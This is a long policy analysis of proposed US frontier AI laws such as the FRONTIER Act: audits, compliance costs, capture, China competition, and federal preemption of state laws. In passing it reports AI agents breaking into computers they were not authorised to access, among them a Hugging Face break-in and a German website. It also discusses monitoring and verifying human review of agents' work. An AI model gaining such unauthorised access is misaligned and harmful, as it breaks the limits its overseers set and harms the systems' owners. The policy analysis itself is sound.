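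Officials should probably ask for all three numbers, since a company could improve any one of them without becoming safer. For example, a fall in unreviewed work would look suspicious if agents were using ten times as much computing power and the company had hired no more reviewers. The numbers work better as a reason to investigate than as legal limits, because a company has more reason to manipulate a number when crossing a limit triggers a penalty.

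### Could an outsider check the answers?

An evaluator with full access could check claims about human review by sampling. Suppose a company says people properly reviewed 95 percent of its agents' changes. The evaluator picks 100 changes at random and asks the engineers who approved them to explain them. If the claim were true, about five would have had no proper review. If the engineers could not explain 20 of the changes, chance would be a very unlikely reason, and the company's standard for proper review would probably be too low.

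The evaluator has to draw the sample from the complete log. If the company can leave agents' riskiest work out of the log, or choose which changes the evaluator sees, the statistics mean little. Khanna's planned penalties for disabling logs would help by deterring staff from removing the evidence.

Without that access, an outsider has to take much of the company's case on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's research tests, staff survey and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but readers of the published report had only summaries.

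Public evidence can provide a weak check. METR staff have looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models have increased the rate of discovery. Nobody needs a company's permission to do this. But a company that finds a better training method has a strong reason to keep it secret, so the public record may miss the discoveries that matter most to AI research.

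Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends a consortium of CAISI and industry to develop ways of verifying what AI hardware is doing, including a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends that intelligence agencies find ways to monitor computing without a company's or country's cooperation. These tools would be most useful for detecting large hidden projects. For example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If a company could account for only 60 million, the remaining 12 million would be enough to run more than 16,000 chips for the full 30 days.

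The meter would not show whether a person or an AI agent had decided what those chips should do. An inspector would still need to see the company's records and question its staff to find that out.

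## Would mandatory rules entrench the largest labs or cost the United States its lead?

Rules like those in the FRONTIER Act would probably do little harm to startups and slow American research only slightly. The worry about entrenching big companies is most serious in two cases. Fast-growing developers might have 90 days to find an assessor when assessors are scarce, and the bill may accidentally cover small companies that adapt open models. Competition with China is a good reason to oppose a halt or a long approval process, but a poor reason to oppose audits and incident reports.

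### Why would companies ask for rules?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for instance by supporting rules they can afford to follow and their rivals can't. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. The company wanted developers to monitor models for break-ins during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements.

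In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who thinks the cost of such rules could form a "moat" around established companies, but also that the protections may be necessary. Kimura runs AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems and might well gain customers from the rules, so his warning doesn't look self-serving.

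OpenAI made the same point in a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". It now reports that its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The opinion newsletter Amuse on X makes the most forceful version of the argument against the FRONTIER Act. It compares the bill to a city that requires bridge inspections but has only three qualified inspectors, each with a nine-month waiting list and no duty to explain a rejection. It argues that the shortage would stop construction as surely as a ban. The newsletter also reports that Vice President JD Vance said in September that he was uneasy that frontier companies were the ones asking for rules.

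Supporters of open-weight models have a related worry. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, warns that premature restrictions on open models could stifle competition or push innovation overseas. When the letter appeared, The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and that these leaders in closed models would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google have since signed, so the split between the closed-model leaders and the letter's supporters is less clear than it seemed in July.

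Supporters usually reply that the rules would cover very few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it would cover only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lehane promises that OpenAI's proposals would also cover few companies, and adds that public standards would take some power away from the leading laboratories because they already write their own rules.

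### What would compliance cost?

No good estimate exists of what the frontier bills would cost. The nearest figure is for a different California bill, AB 1018, which concerned automated decisions in ordinary businesses. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) used four language models to estimate that AB 1018 would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years.

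*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable" and found in its own test that language models consistently predicted much higher costs than official estimates did. A frontier audit could also cost far more than a check on hiring software, because the auditor needs rare expertise and access to secret systems.

Still, Rinehart's upper figure of $0.6 million a year is about 0.2% of the bill's minimum AI spending for the middle tier, which is $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year. The top tier's minimum is ten times higher.

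| Yearly cost of compliance | Share of the minimum AI spending in the middle tier | Share in the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| $0.6 million, Rinehart's upper figure | 0.18% | 0.018% |
| $6 million, ten times as much | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| $60 million, a hundred times as much | 18% | 1.8% |

Paperwork would have to cost about a hundred times Rinehart's upper figure before it seriously hurt a company at the bottom of the middle tier, but safeguards could cost that much. OpenAI says that its new safeguards "require meaningful compute", and if the Commerce Department required similar ones as a minimum, a smaller developer would have to use part of a much smaller supply of chips to run them. The capture objection is therefore stronger against the technical standards that officials write later than against the reports and audits in the bill.

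### Could every company find an assessor?

Only companies in the top tier would need an independent verification organization (IVO) to assess their safeguards. Amuse on X acknowledges this, but then contrasts a $5 billion company with a laboratory of 12 engineers that can't spare the time to wait for an assessor, even though that laboratory wouldn't need one.

The shortage could still hurt large companies, because under the U.S. House text the one-year deadline starts for all of them as soon as a single IVO has room for a client. If six developers need an IVO but the licensed IVOs can serve only four by the deadline, the other two would be breaking the law through no fault of their own and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General might decline to sue them, but a company shouldn't have to depend on that.

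Newcomers would have less time than incumbents to hire an IVO. A company that reached the top tier after the first year would have only 90 days, and its established rivals might already have hired the best ones. This is the clearest way the bill favours today's leaders, though a newcomer would face the deadline only after earning more than $5 billion in revenue over three years.

However, waiting for an assessor wouldn't keep a model off the market, because the bill requires no approval before release and a developer can publish its transparency report on launch day. The bridge comparison better fits the MONITOR Act's licensing system, under which a shortage of assessors would delay launches.

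The shortage could be severe, because IVOs must prove their independence from the AI industry, which employs many of the people who understand frontier models. But an IVO could subcontract part of the work to specialists, so a small group that knows only biosecurity could contribute without assessing a whole company. Fathom expects a competitive market to develop, though it invented the IVO idea and wants it to succeed.

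The bill's sponsors anticipated the problem. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on, and what keeps new ones out. Amuse on X calls this useful but late, though the first report would be due within a year of enactment, probably some months before any developer had to have an IVO. But the office could only make recommendations, and Congress would have to act on them in time.

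The newsletter's own suggestions are sensible: published waiting times, written reasons for rejections, and a right to take valid evidence from one assessor to another. Congress could also start the one-year period only when IVOs have room for every covered developer, and give newcomers a full year too.

### Growing into the rules

A threshold that covers a handful of companies today may cover many more in a few years. Suppose a company spends $150 million on AI this year and doubles its spending every year. After three years it will have spent $1.05 billion, which will put it in the middle tier if it also has a large enough model and $50 million in revenue. At the same rate, its three-year total wouldn't reach the top tier's $10 billion until the seventh year. Franklin's "handful" may therefore remain accurate for the top tier while many more companies enter the middle one.

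Commerce could raise the thresholds and would have to review them at least every two years, but any increase would take at least 180 days to come into force. A company covered by accident might therefore wait two and a half years for relief. However, officials couldn't lower the thresholds to extend the rules to smaller companies.

New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has no such exemption, so it would cover a university that trained a large enough model. That university would probably have the lightest duties under the Act, because even a university with billions in revenue is unlikely to spend $1 billion on AI in three years.

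### Companies that adapt open models

The bill may cover some small companies that its sponsors didn't intend to cover, because it counts fine-tuning together with a model's original training. Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, then fine-tunes it on medical terms using a thousandth as many. The adapted model would exceed the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations because of the original training alone.

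The startup is then a frontier developer if it counts as having "trained" a frontier model using that much computing power, and a court could reasonably decide either way. If it were covered, it would have to publish a transparency report for its new model and report serious incidents. Neither duty is expensive, but the maximum penalty of $1 million a day is the same for a startup as for Google, and a few days at that rate could bankrupt the startup.

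Congress could solve this by counting only the computing power that a company uses itself. But removing a model's safeguards can take very little computing power, so whoever made the dangerous version might have no duties. A better rule would cover a company that adapts someone else's model only if it weakens the safeguards or adds a dangerous ability.

An emergency order would threaten these companies less than it first appears. The order covers modified versions of the suspended model, but it binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. An unrelated startup that had already downloaded the model could probably keep using it, but one that rented access from the developer would lose its product immediately.

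The greater harm to open models might come from decisions that developers make in advance. The bill treats releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification when the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so the developer would have to publish a report. In the top tier, an IVO would also judge the company's safeguards, and it might well be stricter about weights that nobody can recall. If large developers responded by keeping their best models closed, startups would have fewer models to build on and would depend more on a few suppliers, a loss that no estimate of compliance costs would include.

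Microsoft's letter acknowledges that a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them. It argues that defenders need strong models too, and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect. Those are good reasons to allow most open releases, but weaker reasons to allow the release of a model that could help someone make a virus.

### What would have to be true about China?

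President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The fear is that rules would slow American developers and let Chinese ones overtake them. That would happen only if the rules delayed American research by enough to erase the lead and China kept up its present pace.

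The United States seems to lead China, but not comfortably. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China may already lead in open models. In a study by the venture capital firm a16z and OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, open Chinese models made up as much as 30 percent of usage in some weeks of 2025. By January 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times from Hugging Face.

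These figures measure popularity, which depends on a model's price and whether it is free to download as well as on its ability. They don't measure how many months behind the best Chinese model is. They do show that a clumsy rule would do the most damage if it led American developers to stop releasing open models, because many of their users would probably turn to Chinese ones.

The effect of a rule on the American lead depends on whether it delays releases or research. Suppose the lead is six months. If every model has to wait a month before release, customers see a lead of five months, but the developer can use the model for its own research in the meantime, so the loss stays at one month however many models go through the process. If the rules instead make research 10 percent slower, the United States loses 1.2 months of its lead every year and has none left after five years.

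| Rule | What it would delay | Effect on a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reports | Almost nothing | Negligible |
| Yearly audits | Some staff time | Small |
| One-month review before release | Customers' access | Five months for customers, six for research |
| Safeguards that slow research by 10 percent | All later progress | Gone after five years |
| Emergency order on one model, not renewed | That model, for up to 135 days | Most of it, for that company only |
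| General halt | Everything | Gone after six months |

The fourth row deserves the most attention because OpenAI has described delays from its safeguards. But OpenAI adopted those safeguards without a federal law, so a rule requiring them would slow only the American developers that had done less. If carelessness by those developers led to another incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the resulting pause could delay them longer than the safeguards would have.

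A wait before release might even protect the US lead a little. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called *distillation*, but a Chinese company can't do that with a model it can't access. This wouldn't justify a delay by itself, but it offsets some of the drawbacks.

### Protecting the lead from theft

A company can also lose its lead if a rival steals its model. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and the Commerce Department could set minimum requirements. Suppose better security shortens a developer's six-month lead by one month but lowers the yearly chance of a rival stealing its best model from 30 to 10 percent. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the security saves an average of 1.2 months a year, slightly more than the month lost to the added security.

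The comparison matters more than the invented numbers, and opponents of regulation often leave it out. But a rival that stole a model would still need chips to run it and people who understood how to improve it. Security rules also can't guarantee much protection against the best state hackers, whom RAND judged companies currently unable to stop.

Audits create a security risk because more people would see a company's secrets. The bill lets developers require auditors to work on site and forbid them to copy documents, and it allows only officials who need incident reports to see them. These precautions are reasonable, but a government office with reports on every frontier developer would still be an attractive target for Chinese spies.

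### The US–China dialogue

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China's account, as reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, matches the American one on both points, although the governments use different names for the technology.

The agreement was thin. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start working, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share. Neither government committed in its announcement to slow AI development, limit automated research or admit inspectors.

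Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks with China could cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of hacking or biological weapons skills to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November, he also said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange would not by itself commit either country to using those methods. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

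He planned to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA beforehand that she expected no major breakthrough. McGuire thought the September result might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

Even this modest channel gives the United States a reason to pass a reporting law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without them, an American official might have nothing to pass on. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and the company kept quiet, as OpenAI did for weeks about a German website, Beijing could discover the attack before Washington and assume it was deliberate.

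The two countries would also have to agree on what to report. Triolo would include an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the countries to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would count under Triolo's version but probably not under Chan's. If American law required reports only after somebody was hurt, the government could not offer the broader version.

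Congress doesn't need to wait for China before passing a reporting law, because the law would put the United States at very little disadvantage even if China didn't pass one. But if only one country limited the pace of its research, it could fall behind.

### How acceleration changes both arguments

If AI speeds up AI research, developers lose more progress with each month of delay. At four times today's pace, a one-month delay would lose as much progress as a four-month delay would now. Opponents of regulation can therefore argue that even a short stop might be disastrous. Suppose a Chinese developer is two months behind when an American one is about to automate its research, and an emergency order then stops the American developer for three months. The Chinese developer could automate its research first and, if the acceleration sustained itself, pull further ahead every week. Other American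 developers might be close enough to prevent this, but a rule that stopped all of them at once would remove that protection.

Supporters can use the same calculation. A stolen model that can do AI research would give the thief a large team of researchers as well as a product, so security would matter more. Mistakes in overseeing automated research would also spread faster, since each flawed model might train the next one within weeks. If the lead is only two months, no American developer can safely take three months to fix a dangerous model unless China agrees to slow down too. Acceleration makes such an agreement more valuable, although the September talks did not come close to producing one.

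Acceleration also makes capture harder to undo. A newcomer that loses three months looking for an assessor today may catch up the following year, but it would fall much further behind if its rivals were improving several times faster. Any waiting period that Congress sets in days would cause the same problem, so a law meant to last through an acceleration would need shorter reviews, and enough assessors to do them, before the pace picked up.

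## Should federal law replace state laws, and can Congress pass one?

A federal law should probably set a minimum and let states go further, because a state can usually fix a weak rule faster than Congress can. A comprehensive law is unlikely in 2027 unless President Trump accepts it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but to override a veto they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

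People who want federal rules agree on much of what the rules should contain, so their main dispute is over preemption, meaning whether a federal law would replace state laws or add to them. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, according to Saxena. If a federal law replaced state laws and turned out weaker, companies would face less regulation than before. Much of the industry wants preemption, so lawmakers can offer it in exchange for duties that companies might otherwise resist.

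### Ceiling, freeze and floor

A *ceiling* stops states from adding their own rules on the subjects that federal law covers. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would set one by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, their protections for minors, and control over what they buy. OpenAI similarly proposes in its June blueprint that federal law displace state laws on the same risks.

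A court could read "new" to cover only obligations that a state adds after the federal law passes, which would leave California's SB 53 untouched. The sponsors evidently intend a broader meaning, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

A *freeze* is a ceiling with an end date. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. It would have displaced more state law than the July bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) notes that the draft would also have displaced a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated images, audio and video. Neither law is about catastrophes, and the draft would have replaced the watermark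 rule with only voluntary standards.

Trahan told Hendrix that the end date would force Congress to check whether the law was working. She contrasted this with Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, which has no end date. However, the draft's federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Those duties could therefore have lapsed if Congress deadlocked.

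A *floor* sets a national minimum and displaces only weaker state laws. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces the ceiling with a floor.

Suppose federal law requires one audit a year and a state wants two.

| Design | Can the state require a second audit? | When could that change? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | No | When Congress amends the law |
| Three-year freeze | No | When the freeze expires |
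| Floor | Yes, if its rule is more protective | The state can change its rule at any time |

The June draft required audits every six months, so this state would have got its second yearly audit under federal law. A state that wanted four a year would have had to wait.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal floor. A state's auditors might come twice a year but see only redacted records, while the federal auditor comes once and sees everything. If the final text named nobody to decide which audit rule was more protective, a developer could sue and a judge might take years to answer. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring laws to be compared one duty at a time and giving an official a short deadline to decide.

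### The case for one national rule

Developers train a frontier model once and offer it in every state, so they can't easily follow fifty sets of training rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, made a broader version of this argument at a panel on 1 December. Keith reports him as saying that states may define AI products differently or impose conflicting requirements. His example was online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He thinks small businesses would suffer most, and that some might leave a state altogether.

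This argument is stronger for AI laws in general than for frontier safety laws, which mostly cover a few rich companies. If one state requires an annual audit and another requires two a year, a developer can satisfy both by doing two. The laws would conflict only if, say, one state required the developer to publish a test result that another required it to keep secret.

CCIA's chief economist estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the total depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The analysis also counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone, so it can't be used to estimate what the country would gain from preempting three frontier safety laws.

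Chris Lehane makes a stronger argument for a federal role, which is that federal experts are better placed to test models for national security risks. But a state needs much less expertise to require a company to hire an auditor or report a break-in.

### The case for letting states experiment

Illinois lawmakers passed mandatory audits within a year of California's disclosure law. They could not have done so if Congress had imposed a ceiling in 2025. A federal floor would also let states correct federal mistakes. If Congress copied California's definition of loss of control, which requires that somebody be hurt, a state could write a better one, while under a ceiling everyone would have to wait for Congress to fix it.

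Faster AI research makes that wait more harmful. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI." If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, a three-year freeze would cover about six years of progress at the old pace. The July bill's permanent ceiling would be worse here, although the Commerce Department could update some federal requirements without a new law.

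State laws are also a backup if the federal regulator is weak. CAISI currently receives $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The June draft would have authorised $100 million, but Congress decides each year how much an agency gets. If Congress displaced the state laws and then underfunded the agency, developers might have little supervision.

Both the draft and the July bill would partly guard against this by letting state attorneys general receive confidential reports and enforce the federal rules. A state could then sue a company that skipped its federal audit even if the federal government did nothing, but it couldn't require a better audit.

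Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, proposed at the same panel that Congress match the strongest state protections. Courts would then set aside state rules that directly contradict federal law, as they ordinarily do. This seems the best of the proposals, but it could leave companies with duplicate work. If five states required audits on five different forms, a developer might have to pay for all five. Congress could let states choose stricter duties but make them accept a common form, so that a developer could send every state the same report.

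### Reverse federalism

Under Lehane's "reverse federalism", states would pass matching laws, which would bring most of the benefits of uniformity without waiting for Congress. In July, he listed the parts he wanted states to copy: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He wanted them to leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts. They could keep experimenting in other areas, such as protecting young people and the environment.

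But a state has to depart from the common model before others can copy an improvement. California's law did not include audits when Illinois added them, yet Lehane now treats them as essential. A state that required two audits a year would also be adding to the common model, as Illinois did, but under Lehane's plan this might look like the "policy creep" he warns against.

OpenAI has since become more flexible, endorsing four more California bills in September, though it still wants a federal law eventually. Matching state laws would make a federal law easier to write, since Congress could copy them. But they would give more states their own laws to defend against a federal limit on how strict state rules can be.

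### Earlier attempts to override the states

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on it, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. The ban came with no federal safety standard to replace the state laws, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would vote on preemption that came with strong federal duties, though it is often treated as a rejection of preemption itself. Later that year, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill and failed again.

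Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order also cut off part of a federal broadband fund to any state with "onerous" AI rules. EPIC argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. It is right that the order alone cannot do so, because the task force still has to persuade a court that a state law is invalid.

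The administration has sometimes got results without a court ruling. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI law when the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026. In Utah, Fiefia had proposed that large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In a February letter, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Legislators may also have had other reasons, but the letter shows that the White House was willing to oppose even a Republican's bill with duties much like California's.

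### Who opposed the June draft?

The June draft included binding federal duties, which the 2025 ban had lacked. Trahan told Hendrix that preemption without a meaningful federal standard is just a moratorium, and that she would not support one. Two software and technology trade groups backed the draft, but it drew opposition from several sources.

The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper. Its co-chairs, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the union federation AFL-CIO criticised the preemption clause. Labour and consumer advocates had long argued that preemption would take away tools states were already using.

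On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court. The draft preserved state power over how people deploy and use AI, but the line between developing a model and using it is not always clear. Suppose a state required chatbots to refuse to discuss methods of suicide with children. A company could argue that it builds such refusals into a model through training, and that the state was therefore regulating development. The company might lose, but the state would have to spend time and money defending its law.

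Some critics also thought the federal duties were too weak, including a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to the headline summary in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House, however, was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Strengthening the duties to win over Democrats could therefore lose the president's support.

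The narrower July bill won over some critics. Public Knowledge endorsed it, and Trahan credited the group's criticism with improving it, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, noted that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

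### Where the bills stand in December

The FRONTIER Act has not come close to a vote. House leaders sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and the House had recorded no further action by 9 September. The following week, Obernolte said he hoped the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing in November. He thought the House could then combine the bill with other parts of the June draft and vote on the package in December. Liccardo and 106 other Democrats were asking Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards sooner.

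The November hearing does not appear to have taken place. By then Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without him.

Her outline would also strengthen the assessments. The Commerce Department would assign assessors to companies once there were enough assessors, and it could order a company to fix a persistent weakness, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Those changes would fix two of the July bill's main faults, but together with the switch to a floor, they give Republicans and companies less reason to support her outline.

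The Senate talks among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar do not seem to have produced a public bill either. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the agenda when Democrats take over in January.

The remaining route is the annual defence bill. Congress almost always passes it, so members try to attach other measures to it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one such attempt in September. An amendment on GovInfo from Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks may be the same proposal, since it concerns collaboration on AI security risks and defines the antitrust laws. An exemption could help competitors agree on safety measures, as Dario Amodei wants them to, but it would not require them to.

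By late November, the fight over the defence bill was mainly about chips. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both wanted the bill to restrict chip exports to China. Model safety was being handled separately, so the final bill will probably contain no general safety duties for frontier developers.

House members also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, which has more than two dozen members. Its co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, and each already has his own safety bill. The caucus plans to help write legislation and to investigate AI incidents quickly for Congress. It could help identify which Republicans might vote for a bill, but it can't hold a formal vote on one or send one to the floor.

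### The new majority and the veto

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats from January, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues on 1 December. Their count did not yet include three House seats. Jeffries is set to become speaker.

Voters gave Democrats some reason to act. Crowell & Moring report that in one exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Many of them may have cared more about electricity bills than about AI that improves itself.

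Democrats have not agreed on who should write the bill. John Hickenlooper wants a special Senate committee to coordinate the work, and Chris Van Hollen wants a joint House-Senate committee. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a new panel because it could take over or complicate their work.

A bill would then need enough Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end debate in the Senate. It would need many more to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber.

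| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats, as reported on 1 December | At least 259 | 56 |
| Votes usually needed to pass a bill | 218 | 60 to end debate |
| Republicans needed to pass it | 0 | 4 |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed to override | Up to 31 | 11 |

These numbers assume that everyone votes and that every Democrat votes yes. If Democrats won all three remaining House seats, they would need 28 Republican votes instead of 31. But they would need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who voted no, perhaps because the bill was too weak.

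At least seven House Republicans have sponsored one of this year's main safety bills: Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin, Moran, Celeste Maloy, Mike Lawler and Pat Harrigan. Even if all seven returned in January and voted to override a veto, Democrats could need 24 more Republicans. Some of the seven might also vote against an override, because defying a president of their own party is much harder than sponsoring a bill.

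Trump might accept a federal law that imposes light duties and firmly bars states from setting stricter ones, since his White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". But he has since called fears about AI safety a hoax and favored voluntary commitments, and on 3 December his task force was still working through the Accord. Trahan's revision would add duties and keep the stricter state laws, which makes a veto more likely, but it may be the only version that most Democrats would support.

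As a compromise, Congress could let only the federal government test models for weapons and hacking risks, and leave states free to require stricter audits and incident reports. Companies would avoid fifty different tests, and states would keep the powers they can use without classified information. Democrats could attach safety rules to next year's defence bill. Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defence bill in January 2021, so he can't count on blocking one that members of both parties consider essential.

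The three speakers on the December panel disagreed about preemption, but none expected a comprehensive law soon. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one within twelve months, and Butler did not expect the president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be very comprehensive.

States may well act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If those states pass frontier safety laws in 2027, developers will have more reason to want a federal law, and more states will have rules that a federal ceiling would override.
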